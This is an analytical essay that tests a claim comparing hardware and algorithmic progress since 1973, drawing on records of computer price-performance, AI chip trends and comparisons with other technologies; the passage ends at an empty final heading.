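# Hardware and algorithmic progress since the 1970s, and what they imply for forecasts of AI

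## The comparison of 1973 with 2023, and the terms needed to test it

Computers solve problems far faster today than they did in the early 1970s because engineers have built faster machines (hardware progress) and because programmers and mathematicians have found methods that need fewer steps (algorithmic progress). In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at an organisation that studies trends in AI, compared the two in a reply to a critic of his essay, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which treats computing power as the main driver of progress in AI. He wrote that many people call the speed of computers "by far the most salient difference between the world in 1973 and 2023", yet algorithms had apparently improved about as fast. He presented this as a problem for the critic's idea that some third factor drives both hardware and algorithmic progress.

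The remark contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence. Records of machine speed and price can show how fast hardware improved. Measuring how fast algorithms improved requires counting steps or running old and new programs side by side. The claim about what people notice in the past fifty years needs evidence about people, and Barnett cites nobody for it. He also speaks of seventy years of hardware progress, while 1973 to 2023 is fifty; if speed doubles every two years, the extra twenty years add another factor of about a thousand. For algorithms, his essay does cite studies of optimisation software, logic solvers and chess engines. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the studies of optimisation software and logic solvers as comparing programs about twenty years apart, so they leave the years before about 2000 untested.

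These rates matter because many AI forecasts extrapolate them to estimate the year in which AI will reach some threshold. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that slower growth in computing power would delay an AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

### Machines: operations, speed and price

Hardware progress means more computation per second, or per dollar, from better machines. If the same program takes ten hours on an old machine and one hour on a new one, the hardware gain is tenfold.

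The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Computing 2.5 × 1.2 + 0.7 takes two FLOPs. *Transformative AI and Compute* separates such arithmetic from comparisons, such as checking whether one number is larger than another. A FLOP count describes neural network training well because training is overwhelmingly arithmetic, but it would miss nearly all of the work in sorting a list, which consists mostly of comparisons.

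"Speed" can mean throughput or latency. Throughput is how much work a machine finishes per second, and latency is how long it takes to answer a single request. A web server with a second processor can answer twice as many requests per second, but each request may take as long as before. Buying more hardware also can't reduce latency below the time a signal takes to travel, which is a hundredth of a second at the speed of light for a computer 3,000 kilometres away. FLOP per second measures throughput, whereas a person at a keyboard mostly notices latency.

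Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. In 2023 Epoch AI put the price of an H100, a leading Nvidia chip for AI, at about $30,000 and its speed at no more than about 4,000 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 130 billion FLOP per second per dollar. In the forum discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, however, Barnett guessed that the true speed was less than half the figure in his essay. If the speed of a chip then on sale was this uncertain, comparisons with machines from 1973 deserve some caution, especially when they set a theoretical peak against a measured speed. The essay also gives a price for computation of roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This is a total number of operations, so comparing it with a number of operations per second requires knowing how long the chip runs.

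Moore's law is often used as shorthand for all of this, but in its usual form it is the claim that the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which concerns neither speed nor price. *Analysis of Algorithms*, a set of Princeton University lecture slides, gives this form and lists computing power per dollar as one of several variants.

### Algorithms: steps and problem size

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation* uses "algorithm" to mean the procedure by which a computer gets from its inputs to a correct solution. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with less computation. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. Adding 1 and 100, multiplying the sum by 100 and halving the product gives the same total, 5,050, in three operations, which is 33 times fewer on any machine. For the numbers from 1 to 1,000,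 the gain is 333-fold, because the first method needs 999 additions and the second still needs three operations.

Asymptotic complexity describes how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size n of the problem. Sorting is the standard example. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it back past every larger item. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to n², which computer scientists write as O(n²), so a list twice as long takes four times the work. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then combines the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. Its work grows as O(n log n), so doubling the list slightly more than doubles the work.

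The Princeton University slides give the example of a supercomputer running insertion sort at a trillion comparisons per second. It sorts a million items in one second but takes two weeks to sort a billion. Merge sort needs about 30 billion comparisons for a billion items, so a laptop making only ten million comparisons per second would finish in about 50 minutes.

Ignoring constant factors, merge sort improves the sorting of n items by a factor of n divided by the base-2 logarithm of n. That is a hundredfold for a thousand items, 50,000-fold for a million and 33 million-fold for a billion. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* was uneasy about the term "algorithmic progress" because, when a new algorithm has better asymptotics, the apparent progress depends on the size of the problem. The same commenter suspected that most improvements in optimisation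 software exploit the structure of special classes of problems, and asked whether that counts as general progress. The question is fair, and a single percentage for "algorithms" does not show how general the progress is.

Hardware also affects how much the better method helps. A machine a million times faster lets insertion sort handle a list only a thousand times longer in the same time. But people with faster machines do attempt longer lists, and the better method saves more time on those.

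### Converting rates into totals

A doubling time is the time in which a steadily growing quantity doubles. If the doubling time is d years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(1/d) each year and by 2^(T/d) over T years. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of r each year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln r years.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Total over 50 years | Total over 70 years |
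|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 1.30× | 500,000 | 95 million |
| 2 years | 1.41× | 34 million | 34 billion |
| 1.7 years | 1.50× | 640 million | 2.1 trillion |
| 18 months | 1.59× | 11 billion | 110 trillion |
| 1 year | 2.00× | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Doubling every two years for fifty years gives 25 doublings, and 2²⁵ is about 34 million. Doubling every 18 months gives 33⅓ doublings, or about 11 billion. People quote both rates for computers, often without saying what is doubling. Over fifty years, the two results differ by a factor of more than 300.

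Published rates differ by at least this much. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put the growth of computation per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay quoted 1.3-fold a year for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Compounded over fifty years, these two rates give results that differ about 1,300-fold. They need not contradict each other, since graphics processors did not exist in 1973 and the lower rate can only describe a more recent period. Extending either rate backward or forward by decades without checking would still be a mistake.

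Algorithmic rates are more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms for image classification have been equivalent to doubling the available compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Over ten years, the slow end of that interval gives a 28-fold gain and the fast end a billion-fold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that in many domains better algorithms have been equivalent to a doubling every one to two years. Both ends of that range are roughly like Moore's law, so the annual rates could be called "similarly rapid", but sustained for fifty years they would produce totals that differ by a factor of 34 million.

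Converting a total back into a rate makes studies of different lengths comparable. Mixed-integer optimisation solvers are programs for mathematical problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) reports that these solvers became 580,000 times faster on unchanged machines between 1991 and 2013, which is 19.1 doublings in 22 years, or one every 13.8 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar doubling time of 13 months for the same kind of software over 21 years.

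### Multiplying the gains and dividing the credit

Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply because the time a job takes is the number of steps divided by the number of steps per second. A method that needs a hundredth of the steps, on a machine ten times faster, finishes in a thousandth of the time. Bertsimas and colleagues multiply their 580,000-fold software gain by a hardware gain of about 320,000-fold to get a combined speedup of roughly 200 billion-fold.

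Dividing the credit for such a total is harder, because the hours each improvement saves depend on which came first. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours. If its owner first buys the machine that is ten times faster, the machine saves 900 hours, and the method that needs a hundredth of the steps then saves 99. If the owner adopts the method first, it saves 990 hours and the machine saves 9. The job ends up taking one hour either way, but the machine accounts for about 90% of the hours saved in the first case and about 1% in the second.

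Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. The total gain of 1,000 is three factors of ten. The machine supplied one of them and the method two, so the machine gets a third of the credit and the method two thirds. In general, the algorithms' share is the logarithm of the algorithmic gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. For the solvers, 19.1 doublings came from software and 18.3 from hardware, so software gets 51% of the credit and hardware 49%.

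That near-tie is less reliable than it looks, because the hardware figure covers 1993 to 2013, a period two years shorter than the software figure's, and tracks the peak speed of supercomputers. A solver on an office computer would have gained less from hardware, so software would account for a larger share of its speedup.

Another way to deal with the order problem is a Shapley decomposition, a technique from game theory that averages over every possible order. Epoch AI uses it to attribute about 45% of progress in image classification to more computation, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The result still depends on the choice of scale. Applied to the hours saved in the example above, a Shapley decomposition would attribute 45% to the machine and 55% to the method, whereas the logarithmic split gave them one third and two thirds.

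Forecasts of AI usually include growth in spending as well as hardware and algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. They round this down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for only 17% of that growth, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%. Errors in the factors also multiply. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate of 6 for algorithms, and using it instead of 3 would double the annual growth factor and make effective compute about a thousand times larger after ten years.

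Some studies estimate algorithmic progress by dividing the total gain by the hardware gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) does this with the falling price of using language models. It considers only models with public weights, because their sellers have less room for monopoly profits, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a threefold reduction a year, which the study attributes to algorithms. The reasoning is sound, but the remainder also includes any errors in the other terms and the effects of any factors that were not divided out.

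All these calculations assume that a better algorithm brings the same gain on an old machine as on a new one. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), which ran twenty-year-old logic solvers on modern computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers, cautions that the two kinds of progress cannot be separated entirely. Programmers write algorithms to exploit new hardware features, and engineers design hardware around the algorithms people want to run. When a program is fast only on the machine it was written for, part of the gain comes from the combination of the two, and any percentage split between hardware and algorithms has to assign that part by convention.

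## Records of machine speed and price: how far hardware has come

Measuring hardware progress over a long period requires joining several shorter series, each with its own measure of performance, because early machines can't run modern benchmarks. A mechanical calculator, for example, could do little more than add. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, joined such series for 253 computing systems, from clerks with pencils to personal computers of 2006. Later work has largely followed his approach.

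### Joining incompatible machines into one series

Nordhaus's unit of computer power is the speed of a person calculating by hand. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80 has one unit. For machines built before about 1944 he mostly compared addition times. For later ones he used formulas that combine several features of a machine. One of these comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

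power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator estimates how much information the machine handles per operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For a person working by hand, that average is about 16 seconds. Memory has little influence on the result, since doubling it adds only one to the numerator, whereas halving the operation times doubles the result.

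Another measure of speed is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A processor's MIPS rating is its clock rate in megahertz divided by the average number of clock cycles it takes per instruction. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a late-1970s computer, is rated at 1 MIPS, and Nordhaus estimates that it was about 150 million times as fast as a person. For machines since the 1990s, he used SPEC, an industry suite of real programs that includes file compression, chess and fluid dynamics.

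Errors could build up with each join, so as a check, Nordhaus's colleague Ray Fair ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. Moravec's formula, applied to those timings, made the computer 470 billion times faster than a person, compared with 410 billion times in the joined index. Those figures are close after so many joins, but the check only tests arithmetic. Results from realistic programs agree less well. On the same 30 personal computers, released over 11 months, the yearly improvement was 24% on one suite of office tasks and 38% on another. Nordhaus asked the suites' makers about the discrepancy and got no explanation.

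To convert speed into cost, he assigned each machine a yearly rent of 20% of its purchase price, half for interest and half for depreciation, and spread it over 2,000 hours of use. A $1,000 computer therefore costs 10 cents an hour, plus running costs. He then adjusted for inflation using the price index for the whole economy, and separately compared the costs with wages.

Between 1850 and 2006, raw computer power rose 2 trillion-fold, computation per inflation-adjusted dollar 7 trillion-fold, and computation per hour's wages 73 trillion-fold. The paper's abstract gives the range across these measures as 1.7 to 76 trillion. Computation per hour's wages rose more than computation per dollar because wages rose faster than prices.

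Almost all of this gain came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times faster than a person. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five at a contest in Tokyo. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, when relays and vacuum tubes were replacing mechanical parts, though it cannot rule out neighbouring years.

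Nordhaus quotes continuous growth rates, in which a doubling every year appears as 69%. Converted to ordinary yearly growth, his estimates are as follows.

| Period | Yearly growth in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
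| 1995–2006 | 84% | 14 months |

Compounding these rates from 1973 to 2006 gives a gain of about 24 million-fold. Growth was very uneven, with a factor of 18 in the first twelve years and 1.4 million in the next twenty-one. Nordhaus could not explain the slow growth around the 1970s. Because the half-century since 1973 begins with the slowest growth in the post-war series, it is hard to describe as one steady exponential.

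US government statistics show a much smaller improvement. Between 1969 and 2004, the official price index for computers fell by roughly 20% a year in real terms, while Nordhaus's cost of computation fell by about 51%. Over 35 years, that difference compounds to a factor of tens of thousands. Nordhaus attributes it to official statisticians pricing a computer's components rather than its speed, and to buyers paying for much besides computation. In late 2005, for example, the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218. But in his own example, leaving out such extras would change the yearly fall only from 45% to 48%, so they can't account for most of the gap.

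AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) gives three estimates of growth in instructions per second per dollar since the 1940s, all showing a tenfold gain every 5 to 5.6 years, although two draw on the same data. For floating-point operations, the estimate AI Impacts trusts most is a tenfold gain every 7.7 years. Over fifty years, a tenfold gain every 5 years multiplies performance per dollar by ten billion, and one every 7.7 years multiplies it by about three million. Claims that computing has become millions or billions of times cheaper are therefore both defensible, depending on which operation one counts.

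### Machines of the 1970s beside their successors

The fastest computer in the world in 1973 was the CDC 7600, which held that position from 1969 until the Cray-1 appeared in 1976, according to Microsoft Research's *CDC 7600*. A label on the first unit, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *7600 supercomputer section*, lists 36 million operations per second, 4 million bytes of memory and a cost of $5.1 million. US consumer prices rose roughly eightfold from 1969, when that unit was delivered, to 2023, so it cost about $40 million in 2023 dollars.

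Most institutions had far less. John Walker learned to program on a Univac 1107, a mainframe that served a university of about 3,000 students. *Fifty Years of Programming and Moore's Law* (Walker, 2017) compares it with the laptop he was writing on exactly fifty years later. In Nordhaus's data, the median computer of the 1970s ran at about half a million instructions per second and had half a megabyte of memory.

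Epoch AI's data imply that the H100, a modern chip, has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. This helps explain why Barnett doubted the figure of 4,000 trillion in his own essay.

| Comparison | Earlier | Later | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer, operations per second | 36 million (CDC 7600, 1973) | 281 trillion (Blue Gene/L, 2006) | 7.8 million | 62% |
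| Fastest computer of 1973 and one AI chip of 2023, operations per second | 36 million | 1,000 trillion (H100, 16-bit) | 28 million | 41% |
| The same pair, operations per second per 2023 dollar | 0.9 | 33 billion | 40 billion | 63% |
| Median computer, instructions per second | 0.5 million (1970s) | 5.6 billion (2000–2006) | 11,000 | 39% |
| Median computer, memory | 0.5 MB (1970s) | 2 GB (2000–2006) | 4,000 | 34% |
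| Median computer, hand-equivalent computations per 2006 dollar | 1.7 billion (1970s) | 7.3 × 10¹⁵ (2000–2006) | 4.3 million | 71% |
| University mainframe and laptop, instructions per second | 250,000 (1967) | 24 billion (2017) | 96,000 | 26% |
| University mainframe and laptop, memory | 256 KB (1967) | 64 GB (2017) | 250,000 | 28% |
| Walker's first personal computer and his laptop, memory | 256 bytes (1976) | 64 GB (2017) | 250 million | 60% |

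The ratios run from 4,000 to 40 billion, mostly because of differences in price and size. The median computer became 11,000 times faster and also far cheaper, so a dollar bought over four million times as much computation. Walker's laptop is 96,000 times faster than the Univac with all eight of its processors busy, and 12,000 times faster with only one. Because 3,000 students shared the Univac and the laptop has one user, the gain in speed per person is nearly 300 million times.

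The supercomputer row needs the opposite correction. Blue Gene/L had 131,072 processors, so each ran at about 2 billion operations per second, only 60 times the speed of the CDC 7600's single central processor. The rest of the 7.8 million-fold gain came from using more processors. Some of the hardware gain that Bertsimas and colleagues took from supercomputer speeds must likewise come from added processors.

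Comparing the H100 with the CDC 7600 overstates the gain for two reasons. The H100 needs a server, which costs extra, and its speed was measured on 16-bit numbers, which carry far fewer digits than the 60-bit numbers the CDC 7600 worked on. The H200, a close relative of the H100, reaches 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's hardware table. At that speed, the gain over the CDC 7600 drops from 28 million times to about 2 million, and the gain per dollar drops from 40 billion times to about 2.5 billion.

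### Smaller transistors, and why they were also faster

Hardware has improved since the 1970s mainly because engineers kept shrinking the transistor, the electrical switch from which processors and memory are made. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling every year, and he predicted that it would continue to do so for another ten years. He revised this prediction in 1975. Walker describes the revision as yearly doubling until about 1980 and doubling every two years after that, while Nordhaus gives a doubling time of 18 months. Moore's law is an observed trend, which held because chipmakers put a growing research effort into sustaining it and found buyers for the resulting chips.

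Smaller transistors switch faster and use less power, a relationship known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. This made programs run faster, which adding transistors does not do by itself. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's length, width and operating voltage to 70% of their old values. Its area halves, so twice as many fit on a chip, and each switches about 1.4 times as fast because the distances are shorter. Each transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must store per volt) times the square of the voltage times the switching frequency. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the squared voltage falls to 0.49, and frequency rises by a factor of 1.4, so power per transistor falls by about half. The chip therefore runs no hotter with twice as many transistors, yet it can do about 2.8 times as much switching per second.

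Counting transistors understates how much computers improved in these years. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would suggest. Programmers did not have to do anything to benefit, because an unchanged program ran faster on each new machine.

Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Transistors leak some current even when switched off, and the leakage grows quickly as designers lower the voltage at which the transistors switch. This kept designers from continuing to lower the operating voltage as transistors shrank. Packing in more transistors and raising the clock rate then produced more heat than a chip could shed, so clock rates stalled. Nordhaus's median machine for 2000–2006 already ran at 1.8 billion ticks per second, over 300 times the 1970s median, and Walker's laptop of 2017 ran at 3 billion.

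### Several processors on one chip

Transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the freed space to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores raise throughput, but they reduce latency only if a programmer can split a job into parts that can run independently.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's method to 2022 and measured both effects. SPEC publishes "speed" scores, which time one task at a time, and "rate" scores, which count how many tasks a machine completes in a given time. It reports both separately for whole-number programs (SPECint) and floating-point programs. Coyle and Hampton matched the scores to processor prices, removed inflation, and added graphics processors using data from Epoch AI. They published growth rates as base-10 logarithms, which make growth look slower than it is, so the table below converts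 them to ordinary yearly growth.

| Performance per dollar, yearly growth | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECint, one task at a time | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| SPECint, many tasks at once | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Floating-point, one task at a time | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Floating-point, many tasks at once | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Graphics processors (from 2006) | n/a | 39% | 21% |

On single SPECint tasks, growth roughly halved after 2005 and again after 2015, and the rate since 2015 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall in floating-point speed per dollar may reflect higher prices rather than worse chips. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other scientific computing raised the price of processors that are good at floating-point arithmetic, and that supply problems during the pandemic raised it further. Their data come mostly from high-end servers,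 so the trends may differ for phones and home computers.

Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of computation, averaged over four SPEC measures, fell by 36% a year up to 2005, by 19% a year in the following decade, and by 3% a year after 2015. Including graphics processors leaves the 2005–2015 figure between 19% and 21%. These results make it hard to accept the claim in their abstract that the fall has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". A fall of 19% a year is about as slow as Nordhaus's rate for 1975–1985, although the series are not strictly comparable because one uses the prices of processors and the other the prices of whole computers.

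Graphics processors affect the estimates much more after 2015, but nobody has good data on what share of the world's computing runs on them. Coyle and Hampton therefore tried several weights. If graphics processors made up 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year, the overall cost of computing fell by only 4% a year after 2015. If the share grew by 30% a year, to about half of all computing, the cost fell by 17% a year, almost as fast as in the decade before. Weights taken from the list of the world's top 500 supercomputers give a fall of 13% a year. These estimates support only the weaker claim that the cost of computation has kept falling quickly for users who can move to the new kinds of chip. For work that doesn't suit a graphics processor, hardware progress nearly stopped after 2015.

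### Graphics processors and shorter numbers

Engineers designed graphics processors to compute the colours of millions of pixels at once, so they filled the chips with many simple arithmetic units instead of a few complex processors. Neural networks also consist mostly of independent multiplications and additions, and researchers have used graphics processors to train them since about 2010. Later chips added circuits only for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers.

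Chipmakers also gained speed by using shorter numbers. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, but AI developers found that neural networks still work well with the lower precision. As a rule of thumb, halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's throughput. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left. By the rule of thumb, going from 32 bits to 4 increases throughput eightfold, a gain that chipmakers cannot repeat.

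AI chips have also become faster without using shorter numbers. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance has risen by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and the 32-bit trend is similar. Comparing speeds across formats, for example a 32-bit speed from 2012 with an 8-bit speed from 2023, mixes this steady trend with the one-off gain from switching to shorter numbers. A weather simulation that uses 64-bit arithmetic would not benefit from that combined gain.

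### Memory fell behind arithmetic

A processor can only work on data that has reached it, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic, creating a bottleneck that computer scientists call the memory wall. Using a textbook's data, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* that since 2000 the access speed of DRAM, the standard type of main memory, has improved by 3% a year and its capacity by 24% a year. At those rates, access speed doubled and capacity grew 140-fold by 2023. For a program that spends most of its time fetching scattered pieces of data, the access speed of memory is a better guide to hardware progress than anything in the tables above.

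AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, a faster and more expensive kind. Epoch AI's overview describes it as the costliest component of a chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Its makers can improve it quickly when customers pay for it, however, so the 3% figure may not apply to AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index behind the higher figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Counting only operations per second would have missed more than a third of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

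### AI chips up to 2026, and the difference between better and more

Estimates of recent progress in price-performance depend on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling every 2.1 years for graphics processors used in machine learning. Epoch's newer overview gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s and reports that the latest generation is keeping to that pace. Both figures compare chips by their performance at release, regardless of how many were sold.

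A different calculation from Epoch AI weights every chip by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so that doubling the operations by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does not count as progress. By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

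Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then doubled in about a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A fit to twelve quarters with a single jump near the end is a weak basis for a long-run rate, and comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. A longer comparison gives more support to the fitted rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, which also works out at close to 49% a year. The quarterly series stops before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had begun shipping by 2026 but had not appeared in Nvidia's sales by the quarter that ended in July.

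Prices also depend on the seller's profit margin. Nvidia's prices include its margin, whereas Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase in late 2025. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its prices, the performance per dollar of its chips would double without any change in the technology.

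Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling every two years. The newer overview also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year. In its own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies 32% a year. A rate between 30% and 40% seems reasonable. Because computation per watt and computation per dollar have risen roughly together, each dollar spent on chips still adds about as much power demand as it used to, and total power use grows with spending.

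Total computing power has grown much faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth reflects both better chips and larger purchases, though people sometimes quote such figures as hardware progress. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose sixteenfold in constant dollars, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew about fortyfold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips contributed a quarter of that growth and extra spending the rest. Spending has grown more slowly since 2024, and better chips now account for roughly 44% of the growth, based on annual growth of 2.5-fold in total computing power sold and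 49% in performance per dollar.

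## Why speed is named as the largest change since 1973

A survey asking what has changed most since the 1970s would be the most direct test of Barnett's remark that many people name speed first. Less direct evidence comes from people who work in technology or write about it, and from comparisons between computers and other products. On the whole, this evidence suggests that information technology stands out, though it is less clear that speed does.

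### A room without its screens

In July 2019 Eric Weinstein interviewed his employer, the technology investor Peter Thiel, for the first episode of his podcast. According to the transcript in The Portal Wiki's *1: Peter Thiel* (2019), Weinstein suggested going into a room, taking away all the screens, and asking how you would know that it isn't 1973. He thought there would be few clues apart from design.

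Thiel and Weinstein used the test to argue that science and technology have largely stagnated since the early 1970s. Thiel contrasted "the world of bits" (computers, software and the internet), where progress stayed fast, with "the world of atoms", where it has been slow. He said that when he was a student at Stanford in the late 1980s, computer science was a good field to enter, and almost every other kind of engineering turned out to be a bad one. Silicon Valley had been building the computer from *Star Trek*, but nobody had built the warp drive or the transporter. Weinstein dates the slowdown to between 1972 and 1974, and Thiel to between 1968 and 1973. Thiel was undecided whether the cause was that few useful discoveries remained or that institutions had become worse at making them.

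The test is weak evidence about speed. It removes screens, which show the results of storage and communication as well as computation. Weinstein himself described the iPhone as a product of two revolutions, one in communications and one in semiconductors. Many rooms in 1973 also already had a screen, a television. The test also misses changes a visitor can't see, such as a microprocessor in the thermostat or recent medicines in a drawer. At most, it suggests that the visible changes in ordinary rooms have come mainly through screens, but not whether those changes came from faster chips, better software or networks.

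### Rates of improvement in other technologies

Whether computing is an exception is easier to check. The economist Robin Hanson noted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and asked what other widely useful thing had improved remotely as fast. A millionfold gain in forty years averages 41% a year.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, of which 53 showed a statistically significant improvement. Only five improved faster than Hanson's 41%. The table converts the logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly growth and shows how long each technology would take to improve a millionfold.

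| Technology | Years of data | Growth per year in what a dollar buys | Years to become a million times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 132% | 16 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 79% | 24 |
| Transistors | 38 | 65% | 28 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 57% | 31 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 43% | 38 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 13% | 115 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 11% | 140 |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 8% | 170 |
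| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 350 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 700 |

No technology in the data is between laser diodes and polyester fibre. Some technologies did not improve at all. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation, and nuclear electricity became more expensive. The only answer to Hanson's question from outside computing is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell more than 20,000-fold over the period covered. But that period is only 13 years, and most people rarely, if ever, pay to have a genome sequenced, while they buy computation every day.

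The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Farmer and Lafond tracked cost without adjusting for quality. Televisions and cars have become better products, and their rates of cost change don't reflect that improvement.

These figures support Thiel's claim that computing progressed faster than physical technology, but they give much weaker support to his claim that physical technology slowed down around 1973. Testing that second claim would require comparing the same technologies before and after that date. About two thirds of the 66 series are chemicals, and most of those come from a book published in 1972. None of the chemicals improved by more than 13% a year, even though their records cover the period Thiel regards as healthy. So at least one large branch of physical technology was already improving slowly, by the standards of computing, before the alleged stagnation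 began.

Information storage and transmission have also improved unusually fast, as processors have. Koh and Magee (2006) compiled long records of progress in storing, transmitting and calculating with information. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed these records in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, using two measures for each function. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the doubling time became shorter, and statistical tests rejected steady exponential growth. A model with two steady growth rates and a single break fitted about as well as one with continuous acceleration, so the data can't distinguish the two patterns.

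Storage and bandwidth improved in the same way as calculation, which is the important result for Barnett's claim. Better processors do not fully explain this. Farmer and Lafond point out that hard disk performance depends on physical factors unrelated to transistor density. Someone who says that computers' memory or connections have changed most since 1973 could therefore point to the same kind of evidence as someone who says speed has.

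Researchers have measured rates of improvement for only a few dozen technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites 28, with rates ranging from 3% to 65% a year. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate the rest from patents. They sorted US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 technologies. They then calculated how central each patent was, based on how often it lies on a path of citations connecting earlier inventions to later ones. Among 30 technologies with known rates, those with more central patents had improved faster, so the study used that relationship to estimate rates for the others.

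The average estimated rate of improvement is 19% a year. The estimate is 14% for combustion engines, 13% for batteries and fuel cells, and 7% for pharmaceuticals. Only 201 technologies exceed the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues give for integrated circuits. Computers and communications make up a tenth of all technologies but more than half of those 201.

All twenty of the fastest involve software, and the very fastest, the management of computer networks, has an estimated rate of 229% a year. This number is hard to take literally, because over ten years it would compound to a 150,000-fold improvement, and it isn't obvious what about network software has become 150,000 times better. It is also far above 65%, the highest of the 28 measured rates, so it depends on extrapolating the relationship well beyond the evidence for it. The ranking seems more trustworthy than the rates, and hardware has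 no special place in it.

### Why faster chips get the credit

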